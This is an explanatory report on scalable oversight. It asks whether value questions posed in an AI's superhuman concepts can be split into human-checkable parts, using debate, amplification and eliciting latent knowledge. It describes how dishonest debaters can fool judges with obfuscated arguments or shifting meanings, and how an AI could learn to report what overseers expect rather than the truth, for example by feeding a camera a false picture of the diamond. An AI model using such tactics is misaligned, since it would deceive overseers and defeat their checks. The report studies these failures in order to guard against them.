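# Can value questions posed in an AI's superhuman concepts be broken into parts that humans can answer?

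## The question, and what splitting it would require

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work too hard for people to check directly. In one family of proposals, someone splits a hard question into smaller ones, people (or AI systems that imitate people) answer those, and their answers combine into an answer to the original question. The standard examples, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system, are hard because they involve too much work for one person.

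A question about value can also be hard because an AI may come to describe the world in concepts that no person has, and what is good or bad may then seem to depend on a distinction that exists only in those concepts. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) applied the word to an artificial agent's model of its environment. A superhuman ontology includes concepts that no human has and that allow better predictions than human ones. The overseer is the person or group whose judgement still has to settle the value question.

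### A constructed example

In this invented example, an AI surveys the ocean under the ice of a distant moon, where an agency wants to drill. It finds about forty thousand colonies of cells that grow as thin films over rock. Before the drilling starts, the AI asks the agency's ethics board whether these colonies matter morally, so that destroying one would be wrong for the colony's own sake. It proposes that some colonies probably matter and others may not, and that the difference depends on a property for which people have no word, which this report calls K.

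K correlates loosely with size, complexity and speed of response, but two colonies that agree on every measure known to biologists can still differ in K. The AI has good reason to use the concept, because forecasts that use K correctly identify which colonies will recover from an injury and which will merge with a neighbour, while forecasts in the terms of human biology mostly fail. The AI proposes that if people's concern for animals extends to these colonies at all, K marks the line where that concern should stop. The board cannot tell whether this is true, because its members do not know what K is, and the AI's definitions so far have not let them identify a new case.

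### Factored cognition, HCH, amplification and debate

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by dividing it into small, mostly independent tasks, each of which a worker can do with little context. The non-profit Ought researched this approach, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer, then lets you hand up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself during that time. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that you get its reply at once. Every copy can in turn use a hundred copies of its own, so five levels down there are ten billion workers, none of whom knows the overall problem. Ought asked which tasks, if any, this arrangement still couldn't do, and later ran experiments with people on a far smaller scale.

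HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the limit of that process. Paul Christiano introduced it in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each subquestion exactly as that person would with the machine's help. The tree of subquestions therefore never ends, so nobody can build it. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise definition he had at the time of a person's enlightened judgement. For the colonies, the right answer by this definition would be whatever the board would conclude if its members could consult copies of themselves without end.

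Iterated amplification is an attempt to train something close to HCH. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with an AI that answers at random. A human takes a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the AI, and uses their replies to answer it. The AI then learns to imitate the answers this team produces. At first the copies are no help, so the AI learns only the simple answers that the human could give alone. The human can then split slightly harder questions into those simple ones, and the AI learns to answer the harder ones directly. Repeating this extends the range of questions the AI can answer. The trained AI does not keep the tree of subquestions, and may reach its answers some other way. The method worked on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network. But an algorithm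 stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

In debate, two AIs argue for their answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Many other considerations matter too, such as the beaches and the weather in February, but the judge hears only one line of argument. The judge takes it as evidence about the rest because each debater had a strong incentive to steer the debate towards the other's weakest point. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical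 claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a form in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one subproblem after another and the human rules only on the last.

In basic amplification a human has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate the AIs choose them. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage when finding a good subquestion is beyond human ability. That may well be the case with K, because a board member who lacks the concept is unlikely to think of the subquestion that exposes a mistake about it.

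### What counts as a subproblem

In all these schemes, a decomposition is a tree of questions with the original question at the top. A part is a subquestion that an overseer answers without seeing the rest of the problem. Every question with subquestions also has a combining step, which is the judgement that the sub-answers settle it.

Rafael Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020) opened a series of essays that put this into symbols. Harth works with statements, and a statement is in effect a question with its answer filled in. An explanation of a statement *s* is a list of statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ plus one more, which claims that *s*₁ to *s*ₙ together imply *s*. Let *s* be "the agency may drill through colony 12". Then the explanation might run:

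- *s*₁: colony 12 lacks K;
- *s*₂: colonies without K do not matter;
- *s*₃: nothing else speaks against drilling there;
- *s*₄: *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ imply *s*.

The combining step, *s*₄, is thus a statement like any other. Anyone who rejects *s* must reject one of the four statements, and if they disagree with *s*₄, it can have its own explanation.

Each statement also has a difficulty, a positive number for how hard a particular person finds it to verify. Harth calls the set of everything that person would recognise as a statement, together with these numbers, a cognition space. A debate follows one path down through the space, and the path is exactly as difficult as its final statement, because the judge has to verify only that statement. So an ideal debate can settle a question if the correct answer has a tree in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. HCH also requires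 its people to find such a tree themselves, starting without the answer, and few people may think of a proof even if anyone could follow it.

A short statement can still be hard. "Colonies without K do not matter" has six words, but it doesn't define K, and a definition might fill a library.

This bears on what separates a subproblem from a mere piece of a problem. Harth proposes to look at the length of the solution, counting only the information that the larger problem needs. Take the search for the best move in a chess game. Someone who thinks about the position for an hour makes progress, but what she has learned is a tangle of lines, hunches and cleared-up confusions that she could not pass on in a sentence. Someone who works out how good one particular bishop move is may be able to report that it is terrible, and a colleague can use the report without repeating the work. Large software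 projects depend on the same thing. If 900,000 lines of code divide cleanly among three teams, each team needs to know its own 300,000 lines and a brief description of what the other two will deliver. A good decomposition, on this view, is one that hides a great deal of complexity. (Length is only a rough guide. Two very long answers do no harm if a simple mechanical rule combines them.)

"Does colony 12 have K?" meets this standard well because the answer is one word. "What is K?" may not be a subproblem at all. If the only adequate answer is the AI's entire theory of biology, a worker who studies the question won't be able to fit the answer in a message, and the board will have made no progress.

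### Five conditions

Christiano and colleagues set the bar for splitting quite low. Their training scheme requires only that sub-answers help at all, so that a human with several copies of the AI does a little better than one copy alone, and they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. That is a reasonable standard for a training signal that improves round by round. The ethics board needs the finished tree to give the right answer about the colonies, and for that five conditions have to hold:

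1. People can answer the parts.
2. People can judge the combining steps.
3. The parts leave out nothing that matters.
4. The tree is small enough to check.
5. The question has a determinate answer in human terms.

Here is one way to split the board's question:

- Which colonies have K?
- Do the colonies react to damage as animals in pain do?
- Does anything else about the colonies bear on whether they matter?
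- What would the drilling do to them?
- If two colonies differ only in K, may the agency treat them differently?

**Which colonies have K?** This is the hardest part for people to answer. No board member can tell by looking at a colony, but they might be able to follow a procedure, such as reading an instrument and applying a threshold. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar case from abstract mathematics, in which a judge who knows none of the terms can still see that a conclusion follows from three agreed premises. They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they cautioned that although a judge can verify that someone has followed a mechanical procedure, people often reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. The procedure for K also has to be the right one, and whether the AI would report it truthfully is a separate problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge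 (ELK).

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human as a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers, which the rest of the system can query at the bottom of the tree. Asking a question enough times will reveal the right answer if people's errors are random, but not if they are systematic. If everyone reads "K" as "complexity", for example, a thousand board members will all make the same mistake.

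**Do the colonies react to damage as animals in pain do?** The terms here are familiar, and biologists can study the parts one at a time. Does a colony withdraw from heat? Does an injury change how it behaves a month later? Will it give up food to avoid a second injury? Combining the answers is harder, because a worker who sees only one finding can't tell whether it is independent of the others. Suppose the board begins with odds of one to eight that the colonies feel pain, and each of three positive findings would by itself double the odds. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to even, a probability of 50 per cent. If all three come from a single chemical reflex, they count as one finding, and the odds rise only to two to eight, or 20 per cent.

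Irving and colleagues thought debate would handle many lines of evidence perfectly if they can be combined by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about the general case. Combining evidence is still an open problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could combine even correct research wrongly and reach overconfident conclusions about safety, and the forum post of the same name says that existing oversight methods have no good solution for correlated evidence. Combining evidence usually requires value judgements too. In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, someone has to decide how to compare benefits and which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope the AI will learn those judgements from the human. The board has no settled practice of weighing K against anything, so an AI would have less to learn from.

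**Does anything else about the colonies bear on whether they matter?** The transit example has a similar catch-all, an instruction to search each design for risks and possible problems. It guards only against omissions that the searchers can recognise. In Harth's notation completeness is not a separate requirement, since an omission that matters makes the statement "these imply *s*" false, and a perfect judge of combining steps would catch it. It is listed separately because real judges can miss such an omission. The board could examine the combining step carefully and still approve it, because no member has a concept for what is missing. That would happen with a whole-level distinction, a difference that matters for value but can be stated only in the terms of the full new ontology. The board can't tell from its list of subquestions whether K is like that.

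**What would the drilling do to them?** Forty thousand colonies that exchange chemical signals make about 800 million pairs, any of which might interact. Nobody can check a tree with a branch for each pair. Amplification and debate both avoid walking through the whole tree, so keeping it shallow and each step easy matters more than limiting the number of branches. Christiano and colleagues observed that accuracy in amplification dropped slightly from one level to the next, because a correct answer above depends on several correct answers below. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps and each is right 99 times in 100, all of them are right only about 37 per cent of the time. In debate, the judge checks just one path but relies on the opposing debater to find the branch where the error is.

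**If two colonies differ only in K, may the agency treat them differently?** This question may have no answer. de Blanc pointed out that if an agent defines its goal in one ontology and then replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. People developed their concern for animals around creatures in which feeling, learning and avoiding harm mostly occur together. K may not coincide with any of these, and current human values may favour neither colonies with K nor colonies without it. In debate, the judge should reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission. But admitting that nobody has found the answer yet is different from claiming that there is none, and a tree built to give a yes or a no can give one in either case. Two boards might each build a careful tree, with subquestions their members could answer and combining steps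 they found sound, and still reach opposite conclusions about colony 12 because they phrased their first subquestions differently.

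## What complexity theory says about splitting and checking

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or length of proof they require, and most formal results about debate use its terms. These results replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that never contradicts itself, which ignores the possibility that two careful ethics boards might disagree. They concern how much such a judge could settle when two AIs more powerful than it is argue in front of it.

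### With unlimited debaters

An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer alone, and NP contains those for which it can check a short proof of "yes" supplied by someone else. Irving and colleagues showed that debate extends this progression. Suppose Alice makes one statement, Bob makes one reply, and the judge decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply, so the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the check succeeds?" Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every" to the questions the judge can settle. If the number of exchanges may grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle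 anything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

Counting primes shows how a judge can check a claim by following a single path through a tree of smaller claims. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after a hundred rounds only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge has done only some subtraction and one primality test. If Alice told the truth throughout, Bob can't lead the judge to a false claim. The single path is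 informative because Bob would have chosen a different one if it had led to a mistake.

*Debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduced this measure and concluded that even complex tasks may need very few human judgements.

The method fails if the debaters cannot state their intermediate claims exactly. A definition of K may not fit in a line, as a count of primes does, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. When Bob disputes that colony 12 lacks K, she says that by K she meant something like complexity, which the colony does lack. When he disputes that colonies without K don't matter, she switches to the AI's full concept. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy. The system saves a copy of a debater when she makes a statement,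 and her opponent can later question that copy, which does not know which branch the debate has since entered. A debater who shifts her meaning between branches will contradict her copy, and her opponent can show this to the judge.

Debate with cross-examination can decide a larger class of questions, called NEXP, in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check in full. Debate could therefore work even when the argument for the right answer is far too long for anyone to read, provided that a person can understand each step.

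Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues offered theirs as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In the prime-counting example, for example, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. The best exact method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the range. For primes up to a hundred digits, that is about 10⁵⁰ steps, which no real debater could carry out, even though the judge's work would still be easy.

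### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can find them. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one can't point to the mistake, which debate requires her to do.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, because primality tests work without finding a factor. Finding the factors is so hard that much of modern encryption depends on nobody being able to do it for numbers of this kind.

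1. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than, possibly, itself).
2. The honest debater answers yes. She reports that a test T classes the number as composite, and she supports T with a proof in two steps: lemma L is true, and L implies that T is always right when it calls a number composite.
3. The dishonest debater answers no. He picks a number X and also argues in two steps: there is no prime factor below X, and there is no prime factor above X.
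4. The honest debater knows that at least one of his claims is false. To say which, she would have to know where a factor lies in relation to X. If she could do that reliably for any X, she could close in on the factor by repeated halving, and she would have factored RSA-2048.
5. She therefore guesses. He splits the range she has chosen into two, and she has to guess again.

The smaller of the two factors must lie below the square root of the number, so a careful dishonest debater would confine both claims to that range. The range holds about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, and narrowing it to one number takes about a thousand halvings. An honest debater who guesses at each halving has about a one in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of ending at the factor. In practice the debate always ends at some other number, which the dishonest debater says does not divide RSA-2048. The judge does the division, finds that this is true,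 and rules in his favor.

A rule that penalises a debater whenever the opponent says "there is a mistake in there somewhere, but I don't know where" would also penalise honest debaters, because a dishonest opponent can say exactly this about the proof that T works. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very probably sound, and another who says it probably contains an error. The judge would have to sample a very large number of steps to tell the two cases apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If that much checking were feasible, the debaters could write out their proofs in full and have a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

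Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that searching a proof about a primality test for errors is much easier than searching a space of possible factors, so failing to find an error is evidence that there isn't one. They became worried because dishonest debaters could build arguments about ordinary physics questions that had no such giveaway. Building these arguments requires no cryptography. The debater repeatedly asserts subclaims that sound like something an honest person would say, and that are each probably true if his answer is right but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If he makes twenty such claims in defence of a wrong answer, around ten will be false, but he can use all twenty as premises without knowing which ones are false. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each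 debater see the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, but this helps little against a liar who does not know where his own argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it with a fast algorithm that may toss coins and has only a small chance of error. MA is thus close to NP, with some randomness in the checking. It has no exponentially large tree in which a judge can check one path in place of all the others. Debates limited in this way can still be useful, because training an AI takes an enormous amount of computation by human standards, and an argument could be small in comparison and still be too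 long for any person to read. But either someone must be able to go through the argument, or it must be so robust that overturning it would take many errors, in which case checking a few steps at random will probably find one.

### How errors add up

Robustness matters because errors accumulate quickly. If each of a hundred independent steps is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each step to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. With a thousand steps, it would require about 99.99 per cent, and few human judgements are that accurate. Barnes and Christiano described some honest arguments in which the judge would have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in single steps to side with the honest debater, a level they considered probably unreasonable.

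Asking several people helps when their mistakes are independent. If three judges, each right 99 per cent of the time, vote on each of a hundred steps, the majority is wrong on a given step about three times in ten thousand, and it gets all hundred steps right about 97 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a single error invalidates the whole argument. This is true of a proof, but much less true of the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, which can still hold if several of the studies are bad. The protocols that theorists have designed since 2020 depend heavily on this difference.

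### Prover-estimator debate

One response to obfuscation is to stop trying to follow a single path. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, and an honest debater can then win with no more work than writing it out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues considered this a significant sacrifice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), because recursive debate was attractive for sparing everyone from writing out the whole argument. They kept the recursion and gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

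At the start Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which allows him to say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false but he cannot tell which. A random draw from his distribution then shows what it implies for the claim above. If this departs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap, and if it departs the other way she loses.
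4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's distribution. The stakes increase each round, so a prover who finally exposes a bad estimate gains more than she can have lost in earlier rounds.

In earlier forms of recursive debate, the opponent had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, which is why the argument about RSA-2048 no longer works. Suppose she divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each is empty. Bob replies that one of them isn't, and gives each range a one-in-ten chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know which one it is either. Whichever range she picks will most likely be empty, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only a tenth. If she splits that range into ten, his estimates in the next round will be off by about a hundredth. Her reward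 depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice in this game is guaranteed a certain minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable in a sense explained below. They also proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs not much more computation and limits her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Against that strategy, an Alice who is right 70 per cent of the time can expect at most about 70 per cent of the honest minimum, so training that rewards her for winning should encourage correct answers.

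The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get the board's question wrong. Bob's workload also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time. And the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because its construction consults the true answers at every step. Training would have to find him by other means.

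The stability condition limits an honest Alice to arguments in which small doubts about the parts can cause only proportionately small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of flipping, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of flipping, however the flips are coordinated. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which would reduce their share from two thirds to half. The way to overturn it with certainty while casting the least doubt on any one study is to choose that quarter at random, which gives each favourable study a one-in-four chance of flipping. The argument is therefore ρ-stable with ρ = 4.

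If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error reverses the majority, and ρ is 50. A claim that holds only if all of its *n* parts hold has ρ = *n*. Any conclusion that depends on the exact pattern of the parts, such as whether an odd number of them are true, also has ρ = *n*. Long mathematical proofs therefore fail the condition badly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate only for the fuzzier ones.

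The protocol's treatment of unstable arguments is reassuring for safety but less so for usefulness. An honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may also lose. For some questions, she may know the answer and be able to break the question into parts she can solve, but only in unstable ways. The protocol must then reject her argument because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

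The original 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

The same three then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as follows. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with odds he works out from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even to estimate how likely each one is to be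 false.

In the drug example, if Alice says that two thirds of the studies are favourable when a majority are not, she must be lying about at least a quarter of the ones she calls favourable, so a random pick among them has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. More generally, if an argument has sensitivity ρ, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of getting from a false claim to a false subclaim at each level, and at least 1/ρᵈ of doing so at all *d* levels. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 throughout, Bob exposes a false answer in one debate with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and about 290 repetitions raise that to 99 per cent.

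This protocol repairs two weaknesses of its predecessor: its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that the protocol cannot be improved much. Any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, seeing only its answers to questions, needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw reliably in an argument of this kind. Classical methods for computer programs do better by examining the program's code, but using them here would require the ability to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way could lead to better protocols.

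The lower bound applies directly to the explanations on which Harth built his account of factored cognition, where a statement holds if every statement beneath it holds. An explanation with four parts has ρ = 4, the same as the drug example with its 99 studies. But for the explanation, ρᵈ is also the total number of statements at the bottom of the tree, about a million at ten levels, and no protocol of this type can do substantially better than checking them all. Savings come only from redundancy, when an argument has many more supports than it needs.

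Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able AIs with proper incentives, at least one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold in practice. They instead have a verifier question a single untrusted AI. One of their methods works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers in it are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check a few of those answers, whereas it would have to check all of them if the result depended on every one being right. Their other method requires the human answers to follow a simple algebraic formula, which is hard to imagine for judgements about value. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-AI method works for every computation that consults human judgement, so some restriction of this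 kind is unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because human judgement is already prone to error and a conclusion that one slip could reverse would not mean much. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. For the ethics board, this could work with the evidence about pain, where biologists can run more tests of different kinds. It is harder to see how it would work for the claim that colonies without K do not matter. The permission to drill rests on that one claim, and if the board asks about it in ten ways, the ten answers may all depend on the same poor grasp of K.

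### Could HCH know what Ramanujan knew?

All these protocols rely on an honest party that can turn what it knows into claims small enough for a person to judge. Paul Christiano calls a strong form of this hope *ascription universality*. The claim is that for any computation, such as a trained AI, and any reasonable account of what it believes, an HCH tree using at most slightly more compute can come to know everything the computation knows. Someone who learned what both believed would then have no reason to depart from the tree's view. If that is right, a tree of copies of the board could find out anything the AI knows about the colonies.

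Alex Zhu objected by citing Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who wrote down thousands of results, mostly without proofs. Given a computation that reproduces Ramanujan's thinking, a tree of ordinary people could study it piece by piece until they understood why he believed a particular formula. But his reasons may lie in intuitions that no single piece contains, and reverse engineering them might take vastly more work than running the computation did. The people in the tree could instead prove each formula themselves, but some of those proofs took later mathematicians decades. Either way, the extra work is no longer small.

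A defender of universality can answer that the tree does not need Ramanujan's reasons. It can test his formulas on numbers and use how often they hold as grounds for trusting the next one. Or it can imitate the way he learned, by trying many rules of thumb and keeping those that work, which might take about as much work as his own education did. Both replies give up on following his reasoning step by step, and Barnes and Christiano came to a similar position about debate. They distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data, and debate is a way of verifying the first kind. They note that even an honest debater may have to present an argument that differs from how it reached its belief, because it relied on intuitions that it would have to justify to the judge. They believe that many important decisions have no argument small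 or robust enough for debate to verify. Those decisions require either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws, or grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data.

Ramanujan could earn trust through his track record because anyone can test a formula by putting numbers into it. The AI could do the same for K as a concept in biology, since its forecasts about injured colonies either come true or don't. But there is no set of settled cases for scoring the AI on the claim that K marks where moral concern should stop.

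### A form of the question that people can check

The theorems also assume that the question has a version people can check. In the model that Li and colleagues use, human judgement is a function that returns yes or no for any string of symbols, and the correct answer to a claim at the bottom of the tree is whatever this function returns. All parties accept a simple algorithm for combining answers before the debate begins, and people must be able to verify easily that it gives the right answer to a claim whenever the answers to the claims below it are right. The board has no such rule for combining facts about K with its other reasons, and most of its work would be finding one.

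*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the general assumption. Theorists suppose that a function encodes people's true preferences, that this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI, and that it lies at some level of the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes between P and PSPACE that debates with a fixed number of rounds can reach. The last supposition guarantees a way to certify the AI's answer, but it is a substantive claim about human values that the theorems take as a premise.

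Splitting and checking may not work where the AI's concepts are new. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something that they could not, in any reasonable time, break into steps a layperson could verify. Without the expert's concepts, the argument may become so long that even the expert gets lost in it. An AI could likewise answer a question quickly in its own terms but be unable to find the flaw in a rival's argument in human terms. Irving and colleagues add that a debater who relies on unfamiliar machinery first has to convince the judge that it is sound, which might be impossible. And if an AI's concepts do not correspond to human ones at all (ontology mismatch), there may be no way to put the argument in human terms, at any length.

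This problem does not show up in the mathematics. If a debate narrows to the claim that colonies without K do not matter, a board member can still answer yes or no, even if she mistakes K for complexity. Li and colleagues' protocol would treat her answer as the truth about that claim, and its guarantees would still hold in full.

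## Arguments that an AI's concepts may not translate into human ones

A board member who mistakes K for complexity would judge better if the AI told her, in words she already uses, whatever it knows that bears on her question. Training an AI to do this reliably is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through it as a series of thought experiments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. In each round, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible world in which the method produces a dishonest AI. That world can be improbable, because ARC wanted a method that would work however the AI turned out to think.

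### The diamond in the vault

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, which it can operate in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show under that plan. The owners say which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to such videos. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, also leads to a video that looks good. The trick must show up somewhere in the predictor's computation, because otherwise the predictor could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond.

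The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases they can judge themselves, such as clumsy thefts, and hope that its answers remain truthful about thefts too clever for them to notice.

To show why this hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to work out how likely the possible values of the others are. The owners' net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable, and instead have one for each point in space,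 whose value is whatever occupies that point. Two very different reporters would then do equally well in training:

- The **direct translator** looks up what the predictor has worked out about each point in space and converts it into a value of the owners' variable.
- The **human simulator** takes only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what the owners would conclude from them.

If a theft is visible on the video, the direct translator and the human simulator both report that the diamond is gone. If the video shows a diamond that isn't there, the direct translator still reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The training data never include this second kind of case, because the owners could not label it correctly. If the owners mislabel even one of the cases that are included, training will favour the human simulator, because it predicts their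 mistake.

### A formula for the human answer

Christiano has also written the difference as a pair of formulas. A person's model of the world consists of a set of possible histories *s*, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own histories *s*′, with its own P′ and O′. Answer(*q*, *p*) is the answer that ordinary language gives to the question *q* for someone whose beliefs are *p*. An idealised human who has seen the observations ω then gives this answer:

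HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

In words, she considers every history that could have produced what she sees, weighs each by its probability, and answers accordingly. The answer people would like from the AI is different:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)))

In IntendedAnswer, the AI makes the inference in its own model, and the function *c* translates the result into the human model. HumanAnswer gives wrong answers when the observations are misleading. Christiano worried that HumanAnswer might be easier to learn, because it requires only P and O, while IntendedAnswer requires *c*, which might be very complicated.

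Even a perfect *c* loses information. If the AI's histories include bacteria and the human ones do not, *c* preserves the fact that Alice is ill but not the reason, so her illness looks like chance. Information about K could be lost in the same way. Two of the AI's histories might differ only in which colonies have K, and that difference might not yet have affected anything people can describe, such as which colonies recover from an injury. If *c* maps both to the same human history, every question in the board's language has the same answer in both. A tree of subquestions in existing human terms can only combine those answers, so it could not distinguish the two histories, however large the tree or honest the AI. The board would first have to enlarge its own set of histories, which means learning the concept.

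Christiano considered a version of this problem in which machines too small for the human model quietly take control of people's decisions. He tentatively concluded that such gaps are not a fundamental problem, because events that people cannot understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people can understand. If tiny machines biased people's choices towards making paperclips, for example, the AI could point out the pattern in those choices. This is a reasonable reply when the concern is human safety, but it does not apply to the colonies. If destroying a colony is wrong for the colony's own sake, it is wrong even if no one would notice any consequences.

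### Attempts to get better labels

ARC's builder next looked for training cases that would fool an ordinary observer but for which someone knew the right answer. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to deceive colleagues who are watching, and then labels the result. The camera might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer is penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fits every label, but it still misses a theft in which the AI exploits an effect in transistors that no human knows about, because the human Bayes net doesn't represent that effect.

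The builder then proposes to extend human knowledge by having AI assistants speed up science and teach the operator what they find. To keep the assistants trustworthy, people would train them by debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling, which all rely on splitting tasks into parts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these methods had many unsolved problems, but assumed for the sake of argument that they would work, so that the assistants are honest and capable and the operator understands the world as well as their help allows.

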